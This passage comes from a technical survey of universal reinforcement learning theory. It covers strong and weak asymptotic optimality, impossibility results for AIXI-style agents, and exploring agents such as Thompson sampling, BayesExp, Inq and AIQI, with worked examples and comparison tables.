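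Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimizing for a class, a Bayesian agent that gives positive weight to every environment in the class is self-optimizing too. Suppose the true environment has weight 0.01, and the self-optimizing policy falls short of the best value by 0.0001 on a weighted average over all environments. The Bayesian agent's average shortfall can't be larger, and it is at least 0.01 times the agent's shortfall in the true environment, so the agent falls short there by at most 0.01. As the other policy's average shortfall goes to zero, so does the Bayesian agent's shortfall in the true environment, and the weights affect only how fast this happens.

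A guarantee like this would solve the problem of the reference machine, but no policy is self-optimizing for all computable environments. For average reward, the choice between heaven and hell shows this. However long an agent lives, and even if it chooses at random, its average reward is at least 1/2 below the best possible in at least one of two environments, one where left leads to heaven and one where right does.

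The discounted version fails even without traps. In the up/down example with γ = 0.99 and a run of six downs, an agent that has only gone up can't tell whether it is in that environment or the barren one, where going down is never rewarded. In the first environment, it should go down immediately, for a value of 0.94. In the barren one, testing for seven steps lowers its value from 0.5 to 0.466. This holds however many times the agent has gone up, so no policy's shortfall can shrink to zero in both environments.

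As Lattimore and Hutter noted, the definition requires success after every history, including histories that the agent's own policy would never produce. This seems unfair, because a sensible agent would have run the test early and never produced a million ups without it.

### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter therefore judged an agent only on the history it actually produces. Write V*ₜ for the best possible value from step t onwards, given what has happened so far, and Vₜ for the value of the agent's own policy. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class,

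V*ₜ − Vₜ → 0 as t → ∞

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap goes to zero:

(1/n) · Σ (V*ₜ − Vₜ) → 0 as n → ∞, summed over t = 1 to n

In the barren environment with γ = 0.9, an agent could go up at every step except for bursts of seven downs in a row, starting at steps 16, 32, 64, 128 and so on. At the start of each burst, its value is 0.24 instead of 0.5, a gap of 0.26. The gap returns to this size infinitely often, so the agent doesn't meet the strong standard. But it loses only 3.5 in reward during each burst, and the gaps caused by that burst add up to no more than 3.5. By step one million, it has made 16 bursts and its average gap is below 0.0001, and it meets the weak standard in this environment.

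Neither standard sets a deadline. Leike considered a stricter one that requires the agent to be nearly optimal with high probability from some stated step onwards, but he thought it was probably unachievable in such a large class. For any deadline, some pairs of environments behave identically until it has passed. Both standards also measure the agent against what is still possible, so an agent that has already entered hell by mistake counts as optimal there.

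Lattimore and Hutter then proved three negative results. Their proofs use only environments without randomness, but an agent that fails in some of these also fails in any larger class that contains them. They define a policy as a fixed rule that gives one action for each history, so it never acts at random.

### A reward that appears after the agent stops looking

First, no such policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, for any computable discount function. The proof starts in the barren environment, where up gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 0. A run of downs counts as a trial if it covers more than a quarter of the discount weight remaining when it begins. A trial takes at least three downs with γ = 0.9 and at least 29 with γ = 0.99.

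At the start of a trial, the agent's value is at most 3/8, since it earns nothing on a quarter of the remaining weight and at most 1/2 on the rest. The best possible value is 1/2, so the agent falls short by at least 1/8 at the start of each trial. An agent that meets the strong standard can therefore make only finitely many trials. Let T be a step after which it never makes another.

A second environment behaves like the barren one until step T. After that, the last down of a complete trial gives a reward of 1, and so does every later down. An agent that went down at every step would earn nothing on at most a quarter of the weight and 1 on the rest, so its value would be at least 3/4 (0.81 with γ = 0.9). But the agent from the barren environment makes no more trials, so it sees the same history as before and keeps earning at most 1/2. Its value is therefore at least 1/4 below the best possible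 at every step after T.

The second environment is computable because T is a number, which a program can store even if nobody knows how to find it. Stopping later doesn't help the agent, because another environment would introduce the reward after that time. The only alternative is to keep making trials forever, but then the agent fails the strong standard in the barren environment.

An agent that acts at random can avoid this dilemma. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 goes down at each step t with probability 1/t^(1/3), independently of its other choices. This probability is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million, so in the barren environment the agent's value approaches 1/2, even in the middle of a trial, because its next action is still almost certain to be up. Yet the chance of three downs in a row starting at step t is about 1/t, and these chances add up to infinity. With probability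 1, the agent therefore keeps completing trials forever, so there is no step T after which a reward would be sure to go undiscovered.

This simple agent handles only the up/down example, but some agents that randomize their actions meet the strong standard in all computable environments, though no program can compute them. Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper was therefore too broad in listing the strong standard as "impossible", because the proof it cited, by Lattimore and Hutter, covers only deterministic policies.

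### An environment built to defeat one agent

The second result is about policies that a program can compute. For any such policy, we can write another program that runs it, predicts the agent's next action, and gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The agent receives 0 at every step, while a policy designed for this rule would receive 1. The gap is always 1, so the agent fails even the weak standard, whatever its discount function.

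Suppose an agent starts by going up and switches actions whenever it gets no reward. It then goes up, down, up, down and so on, while the environment rewards down, up, down, up. A cleverer learning rule would do no better, because the environment's program contains a copy of that rule. This resembles Putnam's argument that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence.

Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a program that can flip coins might meet the weak standard, though they thought it unlikely. A small change to the construction suggests that it can't. If the agent has two actions, the environment's program can estimate the probability of each and reward whichever seems less likely. The agent then earns at most about 1/2 per step on average. A policy that computes the rewarded action would still earn 1 per step, because that action depends only on the history.

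They also gave reasons not to worry much about this result. The environment that defeats an agent is about as complex as the agent, and the world doesn't generally seem designed to thwart one particular agent. An exception would be an environment containing another learner, where each might have to become ever more complex to outwit the other. This reply is reasonable for most purposes, but it uses weights again, because it treats complicated, hostile environments as improbable. A simplicity prior does the same, so such failures barely affect an agent's universal intelligence.

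### When the horizon grows with age

For some discount functions, no policy can meet the weak standard, even one that no program can calculate. Lattimore and Hutter proved this for weights of 1/(k(k+1)). With these weights, half of the remaining weight at step t lies in the next t steps, so longer and longer trials can still be worthwhile.

In this proof, up gives 1/2 and down gives 1/4, and a trial now means going down at every step from t to 2t. During a trial, the agent's value is at least 1/16 below the best possible at every step from t to 1.5t. Those steps make up a quarter of the first 2t steps, so the average gap over the first 2t steps is at least 1/64. If the agent makes infinitely many such trials, the average gap is at least 1/64 infinitely often and so does not converge to zero.

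An agent that meets the weak standard must therefore make a last trial. As before, there is another environment where going down earns a reward of 1, but only after a trial that begins later than the agent's last one. The agent never finds this reward and earns at most 1/2. Always going down would earn 1/4 on half of the remaining weight and 1 on the other half, for a value of 5/8. From some point on, the agent falls at least 1/8 short of the optimal value, so its long-run average gap is also at least 1/8.

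Making the trials rarer helps when the horizon is fixed but not when it grows in this way. The table shows the share of its life so far that an agent has spent on its latest trial when that trial ends. With γ = 0.9, seven downs are enough to test every delay worth waiting for in the up/down example.

| Step at which the trial starts | Seven-step trial, γ = 0.9 | Trial from t to 2t, weights 1/(k(k+1)) |
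|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.5% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.07% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0007% | 50% |

An agent with geometric discounting can therefore keep exploring with negligible average loss, and Lattimore and Hutter constructed an incomputable agent that meets the weak standard. They expected their negative result to extend to other discount functions whose horizon grows at least in proportion to the agent's age, but they did not prove it.

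Asymptotic optimality needs no weights on environments, but whether an agent can achieve it depends on how the agent weights rewards at different times. Lattimore and Hutter noted that replacing discounting with Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward doesn't help, because all three negative results still hold and the positive result for the weak standard no longer does.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

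Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (Orseau, 2010) disproved this, and the result covers any Bayesian agent whose prior is fixed in advance. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key idea of the proof is to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

A much smaller class of environments than AIXI's shows how this can happen. Suppose a Bayesian agent with γ = 0.9 considers three possibilities:

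- Going down never gives any reward. This has weight 0.5.
- The third down in a row, and every down after it, gives a reward of 1. This has weight 0.4.
- Three downs in a row will have this effect only from some later step onwards. All the possible starting steps share the remaining weight of 0.1.

Going up forever has a value of 0.5. Trying three downs has a value of 0.81 if it works and 0.36 if the agent has to go back up, so trying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 0.30. At first the chance is 0.4, so the agent tries. If nothing happens, it rules out the second possibility, and the weight of the third becomes 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. Even if the agent waits until nearly all the possible starting steps have passed, the chance of success never rises above 0.17, so it never tries again. If the reward becomes available at step 1,000, the agent keeps earning 0.5 per step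 when it could have a value of 0.81.

Different weights could make the agent try more often, but never infinitely often. Each failed trial rules out every environment in which the reward was already available. The weights of the starting steps have a finite sum, so the total weight of those that remain shrinks towards zero as the agent rules out more of them, while the barren environment keeps its full weight. Eventually another trial is no longer worthwhile, and the agent stops trying. If the reward becomes available only after that point, the agent never finds it. Its gap then stays at 0.31, so it fails the weak standard as well as the strong one.

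*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as solving the conflict between exploration and exploitation automatically, since it explores only when it expects this to be useful and stops once it is sufficiently certain. That is accurate if success means maximizing expected reward under the agent's own prior. In the example, a second trial would lower the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at most about 0.44. Asymptotic optimality instead requires success in every environment, including those the agent has good reason to consider unlikely.

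Orseau showed that even with the most sensible fixed prior, AIXI fails to become optimal in some computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) understates this result by attributing the failure to the possibility of choosing a bad universal prior.

The failure also rules out a weaker form of the self-optimizing property, which requires only that the average gap go to zero after every history. Lattimore and Hutter pointed out that if any policy had this property in all computable environments, AIXI would have it too. Their own agent meets the weaker standard only because it can choose its actions and so make sure it explores enough.

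### What Markov decision processes allow

Stronger guarantees are possible in Markov decision processes in which the agent can recover from its mistakes. Researchers usually state them in terms of regret, which is the expected total reward of the best policy over the first m steps minus the agent's own. If regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than m, the average loss per step goes to zero. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) points out that sublinear regret is much more demanding than asymptotic optimality, because regret compares the agent with what was possible from the beginning, while asymptotic optimality compares it with what is possible from wherever it has ended up. No agent can achieve sublinear regret in all computable environments, because an agent that chooses wrongly between heaven and hell loses 1 unit of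 reward at every later step.

Hutter's 2002 paper gave a simple method for ergodic Markov decision processes, meaning those in which some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. The agent acts at random for the first k steps of its m-step lifetime. It uses the results to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, then follows the best policy for those estimates. The random phase takes up k/m of the lifetime, and the error in the estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. The table shows the trade-off for a lifetime of a million steps, leaving aside constants that depend on the environment.

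| Random steps | Share of lifetime | Error in the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.3% |

The best choice is about m^(2/3) random steps, or 10,000 in this case. The average loss per step is then at most a constant times m^(−1/3), so total regret grows no faster than m^(2/3), compared with roughly the square root of m for more careful methods. This shows that ergodic processes allow self-optimizing policies, so by Hutter's theorem a Bayesian agent that considers only such processes is also self-optimizing, whatever positive weights it starts with.

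The constants can be enormous. Suppose the agent can see how many times in a row it has gone down, going up resets the count, and the reward appears only after 40 downs in a row. The process is ergodic, but the chance that 40 random actions are all down is about one in a trillion. The bound still holds for long enough lifetimes, but it gives no useful guarantee for a lifetime of a million steps.

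The guarantees are possible because the effect of an action in a given state never changes. A reward can't become available at step T, after the agent has stopped looking, unless the state shows the time, and then the same state never recurs. This also means that a growing horizon helps the agent instead of hindering it. For discounted value, Hutter's proof requires a horizon that grows without limit, as it does with weights of 1/k², so that the random phase takes up a shrinking share of the remaining weight. In a finite Markov decision process, the exploration needed for a given accuracy doesn't increase with the agent's age, so it takes up a smaller share of a more patient agent's horizon. In the class of all computable environments, however, there is always a reward that takes longer to find, and a more patient agent has reason to look for it.

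## Agents that do become optimal in the long run

AIXI fails to become optimal in some environments because it stops exploring while there may still be something to find. An agent can avoid this by exploring forever but less and less often, so that the average reward it loses by exploring goes to zero. Researchers have designed several agents of this kind, which differ mainly in how they decide when to explore and for how long.

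### Following the first environment that fits

Lattimore and Hutter described one such agent for deterministic computable environments and geometric discounting. It has a numbered list of all these environments and works as follows:

1. Find the first environment on the list that fits the history so far.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment.
3. At step n, start a trial with probability 1/n. A trial lasts about log n steps, and the agent chooses each action in it at random.

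The chances 1/n add up to infinity, so with probability 1 the agent starts infinitely many trials. But trials are rare. With natural logarithms, the agent starts an average of about 14 trials in its first million steps and spends about 100 of those steps, or 0.01%, on them.

The agent is weakly asymptotically optimal with probability 1. The proof starts from the fact that the agent moves down its list of environments only when the history contradicts its current choice. The history never contradicts the true environment, so the agent never moves past it. The agent therefore eventually settles on one environment, though not necessarily the true one.

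Suppose the best policy for this environment did worse in the true one than the truly best policy, by an average gap that didn't go to zero. Infinitely many trials would then start at steps where the gap was large. In each trial, the agent would have a fixed chance of taking the same actions as the truly best policy for a whole effective horizon, so eventually it would. Those actions would produce a reward or observation that the chosen environment excludes, since otherwise that environment's best policy would have done just as well. The agent would then have to drop the chosen environment, which contradicts the premise that it keeps this environment forever.

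The trials must get longer because no fixed length reveals every difference that matters. With γ = 0.9, seven steps are enough in the up/down example when going up gives 1/2. But if going up gives only 0.01 and the reward of 1 comes after 30 downs, always going down has a value of 0.04, four times as much as always going up. An agent whose trials never lasted more than 20 steps could miss this forever. Under geometric discounting, the horizon needed to detect a difference in value of a given size is fixed, so trials of log n steps eventually exceed it. Lattimore and Hutter expected their proof to extend to horizons that grow no faster than log n.

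The guarantee puts no limit on how long the agent takes to become optimal. Suppose it has settled on the barren environment, but the true one gives a reward from the seventh consecutive down onward. The agent must wait for a trial that happens to contain seven downs in a row, which it could expect only after roughly a trillion steps. The agent is also incomputable, because no program can always find the first computable environment that fits a history. A computer with a source of random bits could run the agent on a smaller class of environments that a program can list, such as finite Markov decision processes with deterministic transitions and rational rewards.

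### Optimistic agents

*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) showed that an agent can become optimal in the long run without random trials if it considers only finitely many environments. The agent picks the environment where it could get the most reward from those that still fit its history. It follows the best policy for that environment until its experience contradicts the choice, then picks again from those that remain.

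Suppose there are only two candidates, the barren environment and the one where six downs unlock the reward. With γ = 0.9, a Bayesian agent tests the second only if its weight is above about 0.89. The optimistic agent always tests it, because always going down would have a value of 0.53 there, compared with 0.5 for going up in the barren environment. If the seventh down brings nothing, the agent goes up from then on.

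In a finite class of deterministic environments, this agent is exactly optimal from some step onwards. Each contradiction removes at least one environment, so there can be only finitely many contradictions. After the last one, the agent receives exactly the rewards its chosen environment predicts. The agent chose the most favourable candidate, and the true environment was among the candidates, so these rewards are worth at least as much as the best possible in the true environment.

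Sunehag and Hutter also bounded the number of mistakes. With γ = 0.9, the next 44 steps carry 99% of the weight, so the agent's value can be more than 0.01 below the best value only during the 44 steps before a contradiction. With ten environments, this adds up to fewer than 440 steps.

If the environments involve chance, a history may make one of them very improbable without ruling it out. The agent then drops an environment when the history's probability under it falls below z times the highest probability under any candidate. Bad luck can make the agent drop the true environment, but with ten candidates and z = 0.001, the chance is at most 0.9%. If the agent keeps the true environment, then for any ε above zero, its value eventually comes within ε of the best possible and stays there.

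The argument fails for the class of all computable environments. Whatever has happened so far, some computable environment fits it and gives a reward of 1 forever from the next step. Each time observations contradicted one such environment, the agent would find another, so the contradictions would never end.

### Thompson sampling and kinds of convergence

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, found an agent that can handle infinitely many environments, including those that involve chance. They adapted a method that dates from 1933 and was originally for bandits. The agent repeats three steps:

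1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon.
3. Update the weights from what happened.

The share of discount weight that the agent ignores when it sets this horizon shrinks towards zero as it gets older.

A Bayesian agent compares actions by averaging over all its candidate environments, while a Thompson sampler draws one candidate and acts as if it were true. Suppose the environment where six downs unlock the reward has a weight of 1%. A Bayesian agent with γ = 0.9 never tests it, but a Thompson sampler draws it once in 100 draws on average, and then goes down long enough to find out whether it is true. The sampler has to keep to one environment for a whole horizon. If it drew again at every step, it would have to draw this environment seven times in a row, which has a probability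 of one in 100 trillion.

Leike explained the result by dividing the candidate environments into three groups. Those in the first group have a best policy that also does well in the true environment, so drawing one does no harm. Those in the second predict more reward than the true environment can give. When the agent draws one, it tends to earn less than predicted, and the candidate loses weight. Those in the third predict less reward than the true environment can give, and they lose weight whenever the agent draws from the first group and does better than they predict. Over time, nearly all the weight ends up on environments whose best policies are good enough.

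Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap between the best possible value and the agent's value goes to zero:

E[V*ₜ − Vₜ] → 0 as t → ∞

This is convergence in mean. Because the gap always lies between 0 and 1, convergence in mean is equivalent to convergence in probability, which means that for any ε > 0, the probability of a gap larger than ε goes to zero. Strong asymptotic optimality is stricter, since it requires the gap itself to go to zero with probability 1 over a single infinite interaction history.

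A Thompson sampler can fail the strong standard by testing forever. Suppose the true environment is barren, but the agent also gives positive weight to environments where, from some later step onward, going down three times in a row brings a reward. There are infinitely many possible starting steps. After each failed test, the chance of drawing an environment where the reward should already be available climbs to some positive level, so the agent will eventually draw one. After going down once, it normally goes down at least twice more, which lowers its value from 0.5 to at most about 0.4. This happens infinitely often, but so rarely that the chance that the agent is in the middle of a test at a given step goes to zero over time.

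Convergence in mean also differs from weak asymptotic optimality, where the average gap over the agent's life goes to zero, and neither implies the other. The agent from the previous section that goes down seven times in a row at steps 16, 32, 64 and so on meets the weak standard in the barren environment. But its gap at those steps is always 0.26, so its expected gap doesn't go to zero. Conversely, an agent's life could be divided into blocks, each twice as long as the one before, with the agent acting badly throughout the k-th block with probability 1/k, independently of the other blocks. Its expected gap goes to zero, but with probability 1 infinitely many blocks are bad. Each bad block makes up about half of the agent's life by the time it ends, so the average gap doesn't go to zero.

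*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* lists Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, but this doesn't follow from convergence in mean alone. The theorem about Thompson sampling allows any discount weights with a finite sum, including 1/(k(k+1)), for which no deterministic agent can be weakly asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues also proved a result about regret, under the extra assumption that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

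### Exploring when there is enough to learn

Thompson sampling explores only as a side effect of drawing the wrong environment. BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter first proposed and Leike later revised, explores whenever it expects to learn enough. It measures learning by information gain. If w(ν) is the weight of environment ν before some new evidence and w′(ν) is its weight afterwards, the information gain is

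IG = Σ w′(ν) · log₂(w′(ν) / w(ν)), summed over all environments ν

The gain is 0 if the evidence changes no weights, and 1 bit if it rules out one of two equally likely environments. In the Two Coins Game, three pairs of heads raised the weight of the biased coins from 0.1 to 0.65, a gain of about 1.3 bits.

Aslanides describes BayesExp as a combination of two agents. At each step, it calculates how much information it expects to gain from the policy that is best for learning. If this exceeds a threshold, it follows that policy for an effective horizon. Otherwise, it maximizes expected reward, as AIXI does. The threshold falls towards zero as the agent gets older.

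The falling threshold corrects the fault that stops AIXI from exploring. Suppose the agent sees a 1% chance that three downs in a row have started to bring a reward since its last test. With γ = 0.9, that chance is far too low for AIXI to run a test. But the test has an expected information gain of 0.08 bits, which doesn't shrink while the agent waits, so BayesExp runs it once the threshold falls below 0.08, if not before.

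BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, but not strongly so, because it commits to each burst of exploration. If it keeps exploring, its value drops at the start of every burst, no matter how long it has been running.

### The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner

In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) removed this commitment. Their Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, was the first agent proved to be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance. They designed it for environments that never return to the same state. A chatbot, for example, never has exactly the same conversation history twice.

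Inq plans expeditions. An m-step expedition is a plan that specifies an action for every eventuality over m steps, and Inq always considers the one with the highest expected information gain. At each step, it considers expeditions of every length, including those that would have begun up to m − 1 steps earlier. It takes the next action of the m-step expedition that began k steps ago with probability

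ρ(m, k) = min{ 1/(m²(m+1)), η · G }

G is the information gain Inq expected from the expedition at its start, and η is a positive constant. The more Inq expects to learn, the more likely it is to explore, up to a limit that is lower for longer expeditions. When it doesn't explore, it takes the action that maximizes expected reward, as AIXI would.

The limit keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. For each length m there are m possible values of k, which together contribute at most 1/(m(m+1)), and these bounds add up to 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1.

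Inq makes a new random choice at every step instead of committing to an expedition, so to complete an m-step expedition it must choose that expedition m times in a row. The table shows the chance of this when every choice has its maximum probability. The chance of completing the expedition can be somewhat higher, because other expeditions may require the same actions.

| Length of expedition | Maximum chance of each action | Chance of completing the expedition |
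|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 steps | 1/12 | 1/144 |
| 3 steps | 1/36 | 1/46,656 |
| 7 steps | 1/392 | About 1 in 10¹⁸ |

This protects the agent's value, though it looks very inefficient. Inq will almost certainly go back to maximizing reward after the first action of a long expedition, so its value hardly drops.

#### Why exploration fades

An agent can't keep learning a fixed amount forever if there is only a finite amount to learn. The amount to learn is the entropy of the prior, roughly the average number of bits needed to identify an environment drawn from it. A prior that gives environments weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on has an entropy of 2 bits. Cohen and colleagues kept the entropy finite by giving each environment a weight proportional to 2^(−K(1+ε)), which falls slightly faster than the usual 2^(−K) as K grows.

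Suppose the chance ρ of starting some m-step expedition stayed above a fixed level forever. The agent would complete the expedition with probability at least ρ^m, and its expected gain from doing so would be at least ρ/η. Each opportunity would therefore contribute at least ρ^(m+1)/η to the expected total, and infinitely many opportunities would push the total above the entropy. More exactly, the expected sum of ρ^(m+1) over the agent's life is at most

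m · η · (entropy of the prior) / (starting weight of the true environment)

For example, if η is 1, the entropy is 10 and the starting weight of the true environment is 0.01, the sum for two-step expeditions is at most 2,000. The expected number of steps on which ρ is 0.05 or more is therefore at most 16 million. The total chance of exploring, over expeditions of all lengths, also goes to zero with probability 1.

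#### Why Inq becomes optimal

The rest of the proof has three main steps:

1. The chance of exploring goes to zero only because there is little left to learn. The expected information gain of the best m-step expedition must therefore go to zero, and so must that of every other m-step plan.
2. With probability 1, the weight of the true environment stays above some positive level. If the true environment and the mixture still disagreed noticeably about the results of some plan, carrying it out would be informative. The mixture's predictions must therefore become accurate for every m-step plan.
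3. Inq can then identify a nearly optimal plan for its effective horizon. Because it hardly ever explores any more, it almost always follows that plan to the end.

The second step is the one that fails for AIXI, which learns to predict only the results of its own policy.

Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof for deterministic agents doesn't apply to Inq because Inq never makes a last test. As long as a reward might have become available since the previous test, another test would be informative, so the probability of testing stays above some positive level and Inq will eventually complete one. The chance of exploring at any given step still goes to zero, so Inq's value in the barren environment approaches 1/2.

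The theorem requires a horizon that stays bounded as the agent gets older, as under geometric discounting. If the horizon kept growing, Inq might never learn fast enough to predict that far ahead. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspected that no agent with an unbounded horizon could meet the strong standard in all computable environments. Inq is also incomputable for the class of all computable environments, though a program could run it for a finite set of them.

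#### Tests in grid worlds

Cohen and colleagues tested a simplified Inq against BayesExp and Thompson sampling in Aslanides's AIXIjs software. The agents moved around 10×10 or 20×20 grids. One cell contained a dispenser, which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 when an agent entered it. All agents used γ = 0.99 and planned six steps ahead, estimating the results of their plans from 600 random simulations. The results were averages over 50 runs for each agent and grid size.

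On the smaller grid, the three agents did about equally well. On the larger one, Inq and BayesExp performed similarly and both beat Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues suggested that this was because a Thompson sampler often draws an environment where the dispenser is too far away for a six-step plan to reach. It then has no reason to prefer any direction and moves at random. Even from the middle of an empty 20 × 20 grid, only 85 of the 400 cells are within six steps. Inq and BayesExp don't have this problem, because they always learn something by visiting a new cell.

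These results support exploring for information, but they show little about the difference between weak and strong asymptotic optimality. Inq did no better than BayesExp, which is only weakly asymptotically optimal, and no expedition could last more than six steps.

### Learning values without a model

All the agents described so far use candidate environments to calculate the consequences of their actions. Most practical reinforcement learning is model-free, meaning the agent learns the values of its actions, or a policy, directly from experience. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) presented the first model-free agent proven to be near-optimal in general environments. They called it AIQI, for "Universal AI with Q-Induction", where Q is the usual symbol for the value of an action.

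AIQI predicts its return, the discounted sum of its rewards over the next H steps, rounded down to one of M levels. Its predictor is a Bayesian mixture of rules for predicting returns, rather than a mixture of environments. At each step, AIQI predicts the return for every available action and takes the one with the highest expected return. With a small fixed probability τ, it instead chooses an action at random.

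AIQI can't learn from a 66-step return immediately, because the return isn't known until 66 steps later. Kim and Lee solved this by rotating through N separate predictors, where N is at least H, the number of steps in the return. Each predictor learns from the returns at every N-th step, so its previous return is complete by the time it is used again.

#### Near-optimality

Strong asymptotic ε-optimality means that, with probability 1, the gap between the best possible value and the agent's own eventually stays below any number larger than ε. The designer chooses ε in advance, and can make it as small as she likes. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it is enough to use the following settings:

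- a chance of at most 1 in 1,000 of acting at random
- at least 1,000 levels of return
- returns that cover 66 steps
- 104 predictors

By Lattimore and Hutter's proof, even this approximate standard requires randomness in the class of all computable environments if ε is below 1/4.

AIQI estimates the value of an action by assuming that it will otherwise keep acting as it does now. This could leave it stuck in the up/down example, since an agent that always goes up gains nothing by going down once. Suppose three downs unlock a reward of 1 for every later down. If AIQI goes down three times at random and then once more, it gets the reward and can learn that going down is best after three downs. This makes going down more valuable after two downs, then after one, and finally at the start. The proof uses the same idea to show that if no single change of action would help much, either now or in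 the situations the agent could soon reach, the whole policy must be close to optimal.

The fixed chance of random action guarantees that AIQI keeps trying every short sequence of actions. It is also one reason AIQI never becomes exactly optimal, and it can make learning extremely slow. With the settings above and two actions, an agent that prefers going up goes down four times in a row only about once in 16 trillion attempts.

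The theorem also assumes a grain of truth, meaning that the candidates must include the rule that correctly predicts AIQI's own returns. This is circular, because those returns depend on AIQI's actions, and its actions depend on its predictions. Kim and Lee point out that a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle can resolve the circularity.

#### How AIQI differs from AIXI

AIQI can fail when it has to learn from another policy's behavior. In a simplified version of Kim and Lee's example, each episode lasts several steps and gives a reward only at the end. Taking action 1 at every step earns 1, starting with action 1 but switching later earns 0, and starting with any other action earns 0.2. Suppose the agent's history comes from a policy that, after starting with action 1, keeps taking it to the end only one time in ten. Episodes that start with action 1 then earn 0.1 on average,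 which is less than 0.2, so AIQI learns to avoid that action. This average is correct for the old policy but lower than the reward AIQI could earn by taking action 1 at every step. A self-optimizing policy exists in this example, so AIXI is self-optimizing by Hutter's 2002 theorem.

Kim and Lee also compared computable approximations of AIQI and AIXI on a biased game of rock, paper, scissors, a three-card poker game and a 4 × 4 grid. They ran each experiment eight times. The AIQI version did better with the same computing time because it used none of that time to simulate the future. But the AIXI version can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation, so the AIQI version's advantage was only in speed.

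#### Self-AIXI

AIQI developed from Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. Self-AIXI has a mixture of candidate environments and a mixture of candidate policies, and it uses the policy mixture to predict its own future actions. It estimates the value of each action on the assumption that it will behave as predicted afterwards, then takes the best one, rather than searching through possible plans. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning may work in a similar way, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

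*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the 2023 result as a proof that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI if Self-AIXI's own policy is among the candidates. Kim and Lee objected that the original proof relied on further, unjustified assumptions. Even if Self-AIXI does converge to AIXI, that wouldn't make it asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, because AIXI itself isn't.

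To remedy this, Kim and Lee made Self-AIXI act at random with a small fixed probability. They proved that this version is asymptotically ε-optimal if the true environment and the agent's own policy are both among the candidates. The proof is almost the same as for AIQI, and ε again depends on how often the agent acts at random.

### The guarantees compared

Convergence with probability 1 is the strongest kind in the table, since it implies both convergence in mean and convergence on average over time. "Gap" means the best possible value minus the agent's value.

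| Agent | Environments | Discounting | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's exploring agent | All deterministic computable ones | Geometric | Average gap over time goes to zero, with probability 1 |
| Optimistic agent, without chance | A finite deterministic class | Geometric | Gap is exactly zero from some step onwards |
| Optimistic agent, with chance | A finite class | Geometric | Gap eventually stays below any given ε, with a probability that depends on z |
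| Thompson sampling | All computable ones | Any weights with a finite sum | Expected gap goes to zero |
| BayesExp | All computable ones | Includes geometric but not 1/(k(k+1)) | Average gap over time goes to zero, with probability 1 |
| Inq | All computable ones | Any with a bounded horizon | Gap goes to zero, with probability 1 |
| AIQI, and Self-AIXI with random exploration | Any class that satisfies the grain-of-truth condition | Geometric | Gap is at most ε in the limit, with probability 1 |

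## Traps: why long-run optimality can be worthless

Asymptotic optimality measures an agent only against what is still possible. A robot mower that has sunk in a pond therefore counts as optimal if no policy could get it out, so the standard gives an agent no reason to avoid the pond.

### A mistake on the first step

Hutter's choice between heaven and hell shows why researchers settled for such a forgiving standard. In environment A, going left on the first step leads to heaven, with a reward of 1 at every step, and going right leads to hell, with a reward of 0. Environment B is the reverse. Leike used this example to show that neither first action keeps regret low in both environments. Choosing at random doesn't help either:

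1. Suppose a policy goes left with probability p, and the interaction lasts T steps.
2. In A, the best policy earns T. The agent earns pT on average, so its regret is (1 − p)T.
3. In B, the agent earns (1 − p)T on average, so its regret is pT.
4. The two regrets add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more.

Tossing a fair coin minimizes the agent's worst-case average loss, but it still loses an average of 500,000 over a million steps in each environment. Learning doesn't help, because the agent finds out which environment it is in only after the one decision that matters.

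Asymptotic optimality ignores this unavoidable loss, but it is too weak. From the second step on, all policies earn the same reward, so all are strongly asymptotically optimal in both A and B.

### Why curious agents end up in traps

The agent in that example is merely unlucky. But Cohen and colleagues, who designed Inq, later proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent that meets the strong standard in all computable environments will eventually enter any trap that stays within its reach. This holds even if the agent is doing well and has good evidence of the danger.

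The theorem needs one assumption, that the agent's value can never approach 1 in the true environment. Rewards of 1 can still be common. For example, if every tenth reward is 0 and all the others are 1, an agent with γ = 0.9 never has a value above about 0.94. Under this assumption, every event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognizable situation from which a fixed, computable plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability.

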